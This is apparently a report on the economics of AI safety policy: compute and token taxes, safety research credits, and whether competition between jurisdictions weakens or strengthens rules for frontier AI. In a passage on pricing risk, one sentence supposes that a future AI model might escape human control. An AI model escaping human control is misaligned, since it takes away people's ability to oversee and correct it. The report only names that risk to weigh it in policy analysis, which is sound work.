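| Chance that at least one of two developers causes a disaster, starting from 19% | 22.0% | 16.4% |

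The first row of the table shows why the effect of a tax depends on θ. Doubling performance takes four times as much performance compute in both columns. When θ is 1.5, safety compute has to grow by a factor of eight to keep up, so an industry that expands both kinds of compute in proportion becomes more dangerous, and a tax that shrinks it helps. When θ is 0.5, safety compute only has to double, so the industry gets safer as it grows, and the same tax makes a disaster more likely.

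The worked example assumes that developers cut both kinds of compute by the same proportion, which they wouldn't necessarily do. Jensen and colleagues let each developer choose its best response to the other, and the dividing line stays in the same place. They checked this by solving the game numerically for a wide range of parameter values, and it held each time, but they didn't prove it algebraically. Their model also doesn't let developers leave the industry, even though a heavy enough tax might make them do so.

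The bigger problem for policy is that nobody knows θ. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves with compute on certain benchmarks, and that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size. This is thin evidence of how hard a much more capable system would be to control. People who think control will become far harder as models improve have a reason to support a compute tax, but the tax could do some harm if they are wrong.

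More recent work finds that the number of firms also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In their model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the risk of catastrophe can rise or fall, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a threshold. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can afford to spend on both safety and speed. A tax that took those resources away could then reduce safety. Only a few companies train the most capable models, but that could still be above the threshold.

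A government could avoid much of this uncertainty by taxing only performance compute. In Jensen and colleagues' formula, cutting *X*ₚ while keeping *X*ₛ the same increases safety whenever θ is positive. But the developer decides whether each job counts as performance or safety compute. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the developer could defend either label to an auditor.

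### Making compute cheaper for one developer

A government could subsidise compute for a single developer instead of taxing everyone. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government likes. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one stops worrying about performance and uses its subsidised compute for safety.

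Unless θ is low, a smaller subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely. A modest price cut leads the favoured developer to race harder, so the chance of a safe outcome falls at first and rises only as the subsidy grows. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the government can halve the price of compute for either or both. When θ is fairly high, subsidising only the more productive developer is safest, because its bigger lead removes some of the competitive pressure. When θ is higher still, it is safest to subsidise neither.

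Subsidising the more careful developer isn't always right either. It should get the subsidy if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two developers' beliefs are closer, subsidising the careful one often reduces safety. In another version, the developers differ in how much harm they expect to suffer from a disaster, and subsidising the less worried one is frequently better. That developer then sacrifices less safety once it is ahead, while the more worried one won't sacrifice much to catch up.

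All of this assumes that the prize is fixed. If developers want more capable models for their own sake, even a very large subsidy won't make the winner lose interest in performance. Jensen and colleagues say their result on large subsidies no longer strictly holds in that case.

### Raising money or reducing risk

Much of the current debate about AI taxes is about government revenue rather than safety. Governments collect a lot of money by taxing wages, and they would lose some of it if AI replaced many workers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax mainly for this reason. The AI company would pay a percentage of what it charges for tokens. The tax would apply only to sales to final customers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Companies with revenue below some threshold would also be exempt.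 Each country would tax the tokens sold to its own customers, so a country without an AI industry would also collect money.

A tax meant to raise revenue works best when it changes behavior little, whereas a tax meant to reduce risk is supposed to change behavior and might raise very little if it worked perfectly. A government's aim therefore affects what it should tax. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP, partly because tokens are a steadier measure of the work that AI replaces. If a developer halves the FLOP its model needs to produce 1,000 tokens, a FLOP tax on those tokens raises half as much, while a token tax raises the same amount. This is a sensible reason to tax tokens if the aim is to replace lost revenue, but it has no bearing on which tax would better reduce risk.

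A token tax doesn't fit neatly into the existing tax system. Irwin and colleagues note that a company can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way, secretly swap one model for another, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model produces while reasoning. They suggest that cloud companies check the count against their own records. If that failed, the government could charge a standard amount based on average use, an idea taken from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its output. The first two methods still have unsolved technical problems, so for now the government would need the full inspection. A company that ran an open model on its own computers could escape the tax altogether.

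Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the unusually high profits of the largest developers in response to catastrophic and other risks from large models. Such a tax would avoid arguments about what counts as a token or a training run, and it would take money from the firms that gain most from the risk. But like other profit taxes, it would mainly raise money, which a government could spend on safety.

### Paying for safety

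Tax credits lower the cost of safety without raising other costs. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), propose a credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. They argue that US politicians see ordinary regulation as a handicap that only American firms would bear, and that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capabilities research unprofitable.

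The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a more detailed proposal. It proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for qualifying research. To get it, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and keep a public policy on scaling up its models responsibly.

| Proposal | What the government taxes or rewards | Who pays | How a firm might respond |
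| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token tax, from Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to final customers | The AI company, which may raise its prices | Sell or report fewer tokens |
| Compute tax, as Faivre and Cen describe it | Data-centre compute | The developer or other user of the compute | Train and run less, or build its own data centre |
| Research credit, from ARI | Safety and security research | The government | Do more research, or relabel existing work |
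| Credits with recapture, from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel | Safety research and secure products | The government, which recovers some money from unsafe developers | Do more research and sell products that qualify |

A credit of 25 per cent may be too small to change many decisions. In the example at the start of this report, a month of testing cost the developer 10 and saved it 4. If the testing qualified, the credit would reduce the cost to 7.5, and the developer still wouldn't test. The credit would have to exceed 60 per cent to make testing worthwhile. The government would also pay a quarter of the cost for every firm that had planned to test anyway.

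The requirement to exceed last year's spending is meant to avoid that waste, but it creates other problems. If the credit covers only the increase, an extra $1 million of research earns the developer $250,000 this year and raises next year's baseline by $1 million. A developer whose spending keeps growing then loses $250,000 of credit next year, so it gains only the use of the money for a year. If the credit covers all the research once spending rises, the developer can collect the full credit by spending one dollar more than last year.

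A company can most cheaply report an increase by relabelling work it already does. ARI's eight qualifying areas include data privacy and protection against unauthorised access, which any large software company pays for anyway. Supporters of credits know this could happen. Eyal and Arbel complained in a 2025 draft, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), that some of developers' safety work is "safety-washing". Publishing the findings would help because other researchers could judge the work's quality, although redactions would make that harder in security research.

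TaxProf Blog also describes a proposal to tie the incentives to verifiable spending, inspired by the Orphan Drug Tax Credit, a US tax break for developing treatments for rare diseases. To qualify as an orphan drug, a treatment needs a designation from the US drug regulator, which can look at how many people have the disease. No agency has a comparable test for whether research makes an AI model safer. Taking money back from unsafe developers raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which developers are unsafe, and the tax system needs a safety standard to do that.

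Taxes create the opposite temptation, to describe AI work as something else. Faivre and Cen suggest going by a company's own marketing, so that a firm claiming to sell AI pays the AI tax. This might at least discourage firms from marketing ordinary software as AI.

The choice between taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development also matters in a race. The Anh Han and co-authors compared the two in a 2021 model of AI development. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, both can reduce risk under certain conditions, but only taxes can lead to over-regulation and hold back too much innovation.

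Rewards can still be wasteful. A reward of 40, like a tax of 40, would lead the second developer in the opening example to do testing that isn't worth its cost. Rewards also make the industry more profitable, which may attract more developers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed when there are more competitors, so a generous credit could undo some of its own safety benefits.

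Han and co-authors assumed no international competition or cooperation. A government with foreign rivals may worry more about setting a tax too high than about wasting money on credits, even when the tax would reduce risk at a lower public cost.

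## The case that competition between jurisdictions works well

The best-known argument that competition between jurisdictions doesn't weaken rules is Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), which models local governments that use taxes and pollution limits to compete for investment. In the model, each government chooses the tax and the limit that are best for the whole country, even though it considers only its own residents. Governments that fear losing their AI industry usually assume that competition weakens rules. The model applies to their situation only by analogy, because it is about factories and air pollution.

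### How governments can compete without doing harm

Imagine a country made up of many small jurisdictions. Workers stay where they live, and they all have the same tastes and skills. Capital (the buildings and machines that investors pay for) can move anywhere. It earns a return of *r* per unit in the national market, and no jurisdiction is big enough to change *r*. Pollution hurts only the people who live in the jurisdiction that produces it.

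Each government chooses a tax *t* on every unit of capital and a limit *e* on pollution per worker. Output per worker is *f*(*k*, *e*), where *k* is capital per worker. Output rises with pollution because firms save money by not cleaning up.

Investors keep bringing in capital until the last unit earns no more than it would elsewhere. If *f*ₖ is the output that one more unit of capital adds, they stop when

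*f*ₖ − *t* = *r*.

A unit of capital costs a firm *r* + *t*. Firms compete for workers, so whatever output remains after they pay for capital goes to wages, which are *f* − (*r* + *t*)*k*. The government returns the tax revenue, *tk*, to residents. Their income per head is therefore

*f* − (*r* + *t*)*k* + *tk* = *f* − *rk*.

The tax cancels out because residents lose in wages what they get back in revenue, so it can affect them only by changing how much capital comes in. They do best when the last unit of capital adds exactly *r* to output, which is where investors stop if the tax *t* is zero. A tax keeps out capital that would have added more than *r*, and a subsidy brings in capital that adds less.

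Allowing one more unit of pollution adds *f*ₑ to output directly. It also attracts capital, but without a tax on it, residents gain nothing from the last unit of capital, because that unit adds *r* to output and its owners receive *r*. The government should therefore loosen the pollution limit until *f*ₑ equals what residents would pay to avoid one more unit of pollution.

In an invented example, *r* is 1, output per worker is 4*k*^(1/2)*e*^(1/4), and each resident would pay 2 to avoid each unit of *e*.

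| Policy | Capital | Output | Wages | Tax revenue | Income | Harm | Income less harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax, limit of 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tax of 1, limit of 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsidy of 1/3, limit of 1 | 9 | 12 | 6 | −3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No tax, limit of 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| No tax, limit of 2.25 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

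The government in the last row attracts more investment by being lax. Capital rises by half and wages rise from 4 to 6, but residents suffer 2.5 more harm for 2 more income. A government that cares about its residents would not make this trade, even without a treaty to prevent it.

None of this harms neighbours either. When one jurisdiction tightens its limit, a little capital moves next door, where it again adds *r* and takes *r* away. The prisoner's dilemma between governments A and B arose because the laxer one won business worth 8 to it. In Oates and Schwab's model, extra business is worth zero to a government at the margin, so governments have no reason to loosen their limits to attract it.

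"No tax" here means no tax beyond the cost of the services that capital uses, such as roads and fire protection. Wilson explains in *Theories of Tax Competition* (1999) that a region whose capital pays exactly those costs is indifferent to gaining or losing a little of it. Oates later added public services and a tax on each resident to the model, and the result still held. In that version, each unit of capital comes with a pollution allowance, so the best tax on capital includes a charge for the allowance. The result fails if a government has to tax capital to pay for schools, because every extra unit then brings in revenue and the region again gains from attracting more.

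### States as sellers

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, used this model in a 1992 article to attack the standard justification for federal environmental law, that states left alone would race to the bottom. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) describes a state as selling firms the right to locate there, at a price equal to its taxes plus the cost of obeying its rules. Anyone who thinks competition is good when firms sell ordinary goods should have to explain why it is bad when states sell locations.

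Revesz considers the obvious differences between states and firms and finds that they do little to support his opponents' case. A firm that sells below cost goes bankrupt, while a state can neglect its residents' health for decades. But a state like that would neglect them even if no firm could move. States also compete through many rules and taxes instead of a single price, but this may just help firms find states that suit them. A clean business with many employees can choose a state with strict pollution rules and loose workplace safety rules, and a dirty business with few employees can do the opposite.

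He accepts that competition can go wrong when states respond to each other, but argues that it can then produce rules that are too strict as well as too lax. Markusen, Morey and Olewiler (1995), in *Competition in regional environmental policies when plant locations are endogenous*, model two regions and one polluting firm with large economies of scale. If people mind the pollution enough, each region raises its pollution tax to push the firm towards the other region, until the firm leaves the market altogether. If they mind it less, the regions usually undercut each other. So a federal minimum standard would fix the undercutting but not the excessive taxes, which need a federal maximum.

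This is a good argument against assuming a race to the bottom everywhere. It doesn't establish how often each kind of failure happens, and the overly strict kind looks less likely for AI. A region gains cleaner air by driving out a smoky factory, but driving out an AI developer does little to protect residents from a model they can still use over the internet.

Daniel Esty, a legal scholar, objected that states aren't like small firms in a competitive market, because a state might gain more from slightly laxer rules than it loses. Revesz (1997) replies in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* that a seller already charging the competitive price can't gain by going lower. States could gain from undercutting each other only if they had all been keeping their rules too strict, as a cartel keeps prices too high. The reply seems right if extra capital is worth nothing to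 a state at the margin, but Esty's objection is stronger if it is worth something, as when the state needs the tax revenue.

Revesz's last argument applies even if competition does make rules too lax. Suppose one state is lax on pollution and strict on worker safety, another is the reverse, and firms have no reason to move between them. A federal law then makes both strict on pollution. Costs rise only in the first state, which starts to lose firms and responds by weakening its worker safety rules. If Congress takes over worker safety too, states can compete on consumer protection and then on taxes, so Congress could end the competition only by controlling everything.

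The same could happen if countries agreed on tests for AI models but kept competing through subsidies or weaker privacy rules. Still, it may be worth shifting the competition to areas where it does less damage. Revesz himself says that a federal rule is justified if its benefits exceed the harm it shifts elsewhere. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe would accept more competition over subsidies in exchange for adequate testing.

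### Local preferences and local experiments

The case for leaving rules to smaller governments is that places differ. Revesz starts from a presumption in favour of the states because people in different regions want different amounts of protection, get different benefits from it and face different costs. A national regulator could write a separate rule for each place, but it would need a huge amount of information, and it usually writes one rule for everyone.

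The losses from a single rule can be large. Oates describes a study by Terry Dinan and colleagues of a US drinking water standard for certain radioactive contaminants. Treating water is much cheaper per household in a big system than in a small one. Even with each avoided cancer case valued at $10 million, the standard was worth its cost only in the group of largest systems. Households on the smallest systems each lost at least $650 a year. If each town had chosen for itself, most would sensibly have done nothing.

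This argument has less force for frontier AI. A test for dangerous capabilities costs about the same wherever it is run, and one set of results can serve every jurisdiction where the developer sells the model. Oates makes a similar exception for cars, because building 50 versions for 50 states would be very expensive, though two versions might be worthwhile, as when California set stricter emissions rules. Preferences about how people use AI probably do vary a lot from place to place, for example over chatbots for children or police use of facial recognition. So the case for local rules is stronger for how people use AI than for how developers train the most capable models.

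Smaller governments can also test policies that national governments later adopt. In the 1970s and 1980s several US states let firms trade permits to pollute, and these schemes showed that trading could work and where it could go wrong. Oates doubts that Congress would have created its national market in sulphur permits in 1990 without the state schemes. California's 1967 vehicle standards became the basis for federal ones.

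AI regulators could learn a good deal this way. A state that required outside audits would soon learn what they cost developers. It would learn much less about whether they prevented a rare catastrophe, since most years would have no catastrophe with or without audits. If developers responded by moving, the state would mainly learn how easily they can move. Governments are also likely to experiment too little. Oates points out that local governments do too little research because they ignore its benefits to other places, and the same reasoning applies to trying a risky policy when other governments would benefit from the results.

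### What happened to American pollution rules

Oates reasons that if states had been racing to the bottom, the air would have become steadily dirtier until the federal government stepped in. After that, no state would have wanted rules stricter than the federal minimum.

Congress took control of air quality in 1970. Indur Goklany's 1999 book *Clearing the Air* collects the available records from before and after that date. Oates reports that emissions of soot and other particles had been falling since the late 1940s. Measurements from about 80 urban and 20 rural areas, starting in 1957, show that average concentrations had fallen substantially by 1970. Sulphur dioxide was falling too. Some 82 local air pollution programmes existed by 1956, and cities such as Pittsburgh and St Louis had cleared much of their smoke. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published the book, argues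 that this undermines the usual justification for federal control.

The record is mixed. National emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide kept growing until 1970 and fell afterwards. Swire, one of Revesz's critics, recalls that people at the time widely thought the states had failed badly on the environment. Falling pollution also doesn't settle whether competition works well, because air can get cleaner for years while the rules stay weaker than residents want. Goklany's evidence does show that at least some states acted before Congress made them.

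The evidence on stricter state rules is also divided. States have almost never gone beyond the federal limits on the main air pollutants, as the race theory predicts. Oates thinks this is because Congress told the regulator to set those limits without considering cost, and many areas still hadn't met them 30 years later. Where federal law weighs costs against benefits, as it does for pesticides and toxic substances, many states have chosen tougher rules. That is hard to reconcile with a race unless those rules cost local businesses very little, a possibility Oates says needs closer study.

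Something closer to an experiment happened in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities back to the states and cut federal environmental spending. John List and Shelby Gerking compared environmental quality and spending on pollution control across states and years, allowing for permanent differences between states. In most cases, the Reagan years were either no different from other years or better. However, this method can't separate the policy's effects from those of anything else that affected the whole country in the same years, and many federal standards stayed in force throughout.

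Daniel Millimet instead fitted a model to the years before Reagan, used it to predict spending and emissions without decentralisation, and compared the predictions with what happened under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Oates, writing from a draft, reported support for a race to the top in both spending on pollution control and nitrogen oxide emissions. In the published version, *Assessing the Empirical Impact of Environmental Federalism* (Millimet, 2003), however, decentralisation had no visible effect on spending before the mid-1980s, after which spending was consistent with a race to the top. It had no statistically significant effect on emissions of nitrogen oxides or sulphur dioxide. Higher spending with no detectable change in pollution is weak support for a race to the top, but it doesn't fit a race to the bottom either.

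Fredriksson and Millimet studied states from 1977 to 1994 and found that a state spent more on pollution control when its neighbours had stricter policies, while lax neighbours had no apparent effect. In a race to the bottom, lax neighbours should matter most, because they might draw away a state's factories.

Some evidence is less reassuring. Kirsten Engel surveyed officials in state environmental agencies, and about 88 per cent said that concern about where industry would locate affected environmental decisions in their state. Oates replies, correctly, that competition can exist without making rules too lax, but these officials clearly thought their states had something to gain from attracting industry.

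Independent countries are a closer comparison for AI than US states, because no higher government can set a minimum for them. Tang (2019), in *Essays on Competition*, studied 26 mostly rich countries from 1990 to 2012 and found that they follow each other's environmental policies. If competition for investment were the reason, countries without tight capital controls should respond more strongly than countries with them, but Tang found no statistically significant difference. The response was stronger within the EU and grew after countries adopted the euro, which suggests coordination. One of Tang's estimates is that a one-point rise in strictness elsewhere leads to a 1.06-point rise at home. That number is hard to take literally, because countries that copied each other so strongly would keep pushing their policies further in whatever direction they started.

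Experts still disagree. Millimet (2014), in *Environmental Federalism*, quotes one legal scholar who sees a strong general case for decentralisation and an economist, Arik Levinson, who concludes that local control will be inefficient in most practical circumstances. On balance, the studies suggest that a general race to the bottom in US pollution rules is unlikely. They offer little evidence about how a government would treat an industry it thought would decide its economic or military future.

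### Which assumptions fit frontier AI

Oates and Schwab's result depends on many conditions, most of which Millimet's survey sets out. Capital must move freely, and investors must know what each jurisdiction offers. There must be many jurisdictions, each too small to affect the return on capital. Profits must stay with local residents, and governments must know what is good for those residents and pursue it. Governments must also meet Oates's two conditions, which are that they have a full set of taxes and don't act strategically. Finally, the harm must stay within the jurisdiction where it arises.

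The United States, China and the EU are all large enough to affect the market for frontier AI, unlike the small jurisdictions in the model. *Environmental Standards in a Large Open Economy* shows that a large country can still reach the efficient outcome if it has a separate tax on capital and sets it at the best rate, which is no longer zero. Strategic behaviour is a bigger problem than size. The model's small jurisdictions never react to one another, but with so few governments involved in frontier AI, each can see what the others are doing and expect them to respond.

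It's also doubtful that residents benefit in the way the model describes. In the model, capital helps residents by raising their wages, but a data centre needs an enormous amount of capital and few workers. The profits of an AI company go to shareholders who may live anywhere. Kunce and Shogren (2005), in *On Efficiency of Decentralized Environmental Regulation*, argue that Oates and Schwab's result is unlikely to hold in practice, partly because residents don't receive everything that firms gain from permission to pollute. On its own, this would make a government too strict, since it would bear all the local harm for only some of the gain. But a government may also want the industry for tax revenue or national security, and then it does gain something by attracting it.

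The condition that a government have a full set of taxes is hard to meet. Revesz says researchers disagree about whether US states tax capital more or less than it costs them in services, and the answer determines whether the states' environmental rules err towards being too lax or too strict. The same uncertainty applies to a government that taxes AI companies' profits while subsidising their data centres.

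The case for competition also assumes that governments know the harm. Oates argues that local people will care about the distant future because future pollution lowers the price of their houses today. This argument works only when buyers can foresee the damage. A town can find out that a landfill will leak, but nobody knows how much to take off the price of a house for the chance that a future AI model escapes human control. That risk is also no greater for a house next to the developer's office than for one on another continent.

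That is also why the condition that harm stays within the jurisdiction is the one that fits frontier AI least. Revesz, a leading defender of competition between states, considers pollution that crosses state lines a compelling reason for federal regulation when the states can't negotiate a solution.

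## The case that competition drives safety rules down

Competition does no harm in Oates and Schwab's model because a government there can leave capital untaxed and raise money in other ways. Many governments can't, and Oates had already described the consequence in 1972. Local officials who want to attract business keep taxes low, and then spend less on public services than those services are worth. When every town does this, none gains an advantage and all have worse services. Wilson counts two 1986 models, his own and one by George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, among the first to express this idea mathematically. Both are about ordinary industrial capital, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

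### When a government has to tax capital

As in Oates and Schwab's model, there are many small jurisdictions, only capital can move, and investors bring in a unit only if it produces at least *r* + *t*, the return elsewhere plus the local tax. Here the total amount of capital is fixed, and each government has to pay for public services with *t*. Residents would be better off if each paid a fixed sum instead, but the government cannot levy such a tax.

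Suppose *r* is 15 and *t* is 5, and a government wants to spend 100 on an office to inspect AI developers. It has to raise the tax a little, which drives away five units of capital that had brought in 25 in revenue. The tax increase therefore has to take 125 from residents, who pay through lower wages. The government will open the office only if it is worth at least 125 to them.

But the five units of capital have moved to other jurisdictions, which now collect an extra 25 between them. The office therefore costs everyone together only 100. If it is worth 110, it should open, but it won't.

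In general, the government keeps spending until the marginal benefit of public services, MB, is related to their marginal cost, MC, by

MB = MC / (1 − *τε*),

where *τ* is the tax as a share of the full cost of capital, *t*/(*r* + *t*), and *ε* is the percentage of capital that leaves when that cost rises by 1 per cent. In the example, *τ* is 0.25 and *ε* is 0.8, so each 1 of spending has to be worth 1.25. If *ε* were 2, it would have to be worth 2.

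This result applies to small jurisdictions. A large jurisdiction can also change the return on capital everywhere, and Wilson finds that this leads to inefficient differences between jurisdictions' policies. That effect alone doesn't mean taxes are too low overall.

Wilson also describes the economist Hans-Werner Sinn's answer to Revesz's question about why competition should be good among firms but bad among states. Governments mostly do what private markets did badly, so if governments have to compete like firms, the same problems are likely to return. Sinn argued from a series of examples, which give reason to suspect that competition among governments is harmful but don't prove it. His argument fits AI safety well, since a government may neglect harm to foreigners much as a developer neglects harm to everybody else.

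### How the need for revenue weakens a standard

The same tax can make a government's safety standards too weak. One more unit of capital produces *r* + *t* and costs *r*, so the jurisdiction gains *t* from each unit that arrives. A government will count this gain when it decides how strict to be.

Suppose a laxer testing rule would add 50 to output and cause 55 in harm, all of it to local residents. The government should keep the stricter rule. But if the laxer rule also attracts two units of capital, and the tax *t* on each unit is 5, the government collects another 10. The gain now looks like 60, so the government relaxes the rule.

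| | Jurisdiction that relaxes | Other jurisdictions | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tax revenue | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Harm | −55 | 0 | −55 |
| Total | 5 | −10 | −5 |

If all the jurisdictions relax their rules, capital has no reason to move and nobody collects the extra 10. Each has 50 more output and 55 more harm. None of the harm crosses a border in this example, so the need for revenue alone can cause a race to the bottom. Oates and Schwab also found that when governments tax capital, for whatever reason, they set pollution limits that are too loose.

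How much this matters for AI depends on the size of *t*, which doesn't have to be a tax. Wilson's formulas apply to any difference between what capital is worth to a jurisdiction and what it costs. He notes that unemployment gives governments another reason to compete, because investment brings jobs. A government that thinks AI is vital to its security may value a developer's presence far more than the taxes the developer pays, and that extra value would enter the formulas in the same way.

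The result also depends on the assumption that the total amount of capital is fixed. If one of the two units in the example were investment that would not otherwise have happened, the other jurisdictions would lose only 5, and the total for everyone would be zero instead of −5. AI is a growing industry, so a laxer jurisdiction may add some investment as well as take some from its neighbours.

### Companies that look for the weakest rule

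In the tax models, capital goes wherever it earns most. AI companies can also lobby governments, threaten to leave, or break the rules. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game between governments and companies, but do not quantify it.

The game starts with one government deciding whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses whether to comply or evade. If a company evades, the government can tolerate it or enforce the rule more aggressively, for example by applying it to conduct abroad that affects people at home. A company that finds this too burdensome can leave the market, as Google and Meta left China instead of complying with its censorship laws.

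When there is more than one government, companies can exploit the differences between jurisdictions' rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. A company can share the gains with a government that agrees to be lax. Suppose a strict rule costs a developer 30 a year. If a small country offers to host it without the rule, the developer can bring the country taxes and jobs worth 10 and still gain 20. The country may benefit even if the developer's models cause a lot of harm, provided most of it happens elsewhere.

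Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible global outcomes. The table's last column adds what each would probably mean for safety standards.

| Outcome | What governments and companies do | Probable effect on safety standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many local regimes | Governments regulate separately and accept some evasion | Strict in some places, with gaps between them |
| Harmonisation | Governments align their rules, for example by treaty | As strict or as weak as the shared rules |
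| "Brussels effect" | Companies follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere | Stricter worldwide |
| "Splinternet" | Countries insist on their own rules, and companies build separate products or leave | Different in each country, with less arbitrage |

Competition can lead to stricter rules. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple switched to them worldwide because making two versions would have cost more. Lancieri and colleagues doubt the same will happen with AI, because Meta and Apple have instead delayed or avoided releasing some of their latest AI models in Europe. They expect countries to act independently on issues such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefits are clear.

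People who make this case worry most that countries will harmonise their rules at a level the companies chose. This would look like a success for international cooperation, but the rules would be weak everywhere and no strict jurisdiction would be left for comparison. A government can try to avoid arbitrage by closing its market to models made under weaker rules, but the more firmly it does so, the more it splits the world market, which makes AI more expensive to develop and slower to spread.

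### Whether deregulating helps the country that does it

The fear that countries will race resembles an older one about companies. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first formally modelled AI races between developers in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition makes companies neglect safety only if being first is valuable. Often it isn't, since a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when enough firms are racing, they keep going even if reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

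Governments that relax their rules to win a race between countries assume that being first is valuable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is the only goal. The policy makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and going faster without those rules makes the country safer.

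As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in the 13 months to early 2025, though a gap that closed quickly could open again. If new capabilities do spread between countries within months, a country that gives up its lead for safety loses little, but it doesn't gain much protection either, because a foreign developer will soon have an equally dangerous model.

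Abiri's evidence on the cost of rules comes largely from environmental regulation. One review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, finds that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This is a fair reply to people who say that any rule means losing the race. It is much less relevant to a rule that stops a developer from releasing its best model for six months, since few environmental rules hold back a firm's main product in a similar way.

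Abiri's strongest argument is probably about security. Rules on tracing AI-generated content, screening orders for synthetic DNA and evaluating dangerous models protect the country that has them. A government that drops them to develop AI faster makes disinformation and biological attacks easier at home, and its lead in AI doesn't undo that.

If Abiri is right about all three, though, this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. A government that deregulates would harm its own country, so it could stop without waiting for others. The remedy would then be to persuade governments that deregulation is a mistake, or to reduce the influence of the companies that profit from it. An agreement would still help with harm that crosses borders.

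Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, also argues that the United States can have reason to regulate AI before China does. Americans benefit from limits on air pollution from power plants whatever China does, and even limits on greenhouse gases have some domestic benefits. AI rules that prevent fraud or accidents at home have domestic benefits too, and a government can compare those benefits with the costs without waiting for an agreement. But a rule that is worth having on domestic grounds might still be much weaker than the one all countries would choose together.

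China has also regulated AI without waiting for other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that it began seriously regulating AI in 2021, with rules on recommendation algorithms and then on deepfakes, and has kept competing with the United States. Its most important rule, from 2023, covers generative AI and is mainly meant to stop models used by the public from producing content the government forbids. So a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete. But China might not accept the same burden to protect foreigners from a catastrophe, because censorship benefits the Chinese government itself.

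### Common floors and central rules

People who think competition weakens rules usually want a minimum standard for all jurisdictions. Suppose three jurisdictions differ in how much they gain from testing, and competition has led each to require less testing than it would if they could all commit together.

| Weeks of testing required | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If all could commit together | 2 | 4 | 9 |
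| Under competition | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| With a common minimum of 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| With one rule of 4 that replaces local rules | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A minimum of 2 weeks corrects A's rule but doesn't directly affect the others. B and C might still require a bit more testing, since A could no longer undercut them by as much. A minimum of 4 weeks would also correct B's rule, but it would require two extra weeks of testing in A that aren't worth it there. If the members have to agree unanimously, A may refuse any minimum above 2 weeks.

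A central rule that replaces local ones can make things worse than competition did. In the table, it leaves C with three weeks less testing than before. The fear of a race to the bottom justifies stopping jurisdictions from being too lax, but not from being stricter. Anyone who wants to override stricter local rules needs a different argument, usually that companies can't cope with dozens of different laws.

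Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an opinion article in a student newspaper, mixes two arguments. It predicts that US states will cut their rules to attract AI companies, or else use rules to extract political favours. Its example is an imagined ban on storing private data in Northern Virginia, where cloud companies have built so much that they can't easily leave. The state could therefore impose harsh rules, which would be the opposite of a race to the bottom. A federal limit on how strict state rules can be might prevent this, but a federal minimum standard wouldn't.

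Jurisdictions that share a standard can still compete by not enforcing it. The EU's data protection law is the same in every member state, but Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies avoided enforcement by capturing the Irish privacy regulator. A shared rule on testing AI models would face the same problem if each government inspected its own developers, because a government could keep the rule and send fewer inspectors.

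Where no central government exists, some countries could form a club with common rules. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation between companies easier: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a large shared loss if everyone cheats, a small loss for a party that cooperates alone, and a small gain for a party that cheats. Most of these also apply to governments.

A club can change the last two. In the opening example of two governments, business worth 8 moved to whichever was laxer. Suppose both governments ban the sale of any model that hasn't passed the tests, wherever it was trained, and this stops the business from moving. A government that is lax alone then gets 20 instead of 28, which is less than the 24 it gets if both are strict. A government that is strict alone gets 14 instead of 6, which is more than the 10 it gets if both are lax. Each government now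 does better by being strict, whatever the other does.

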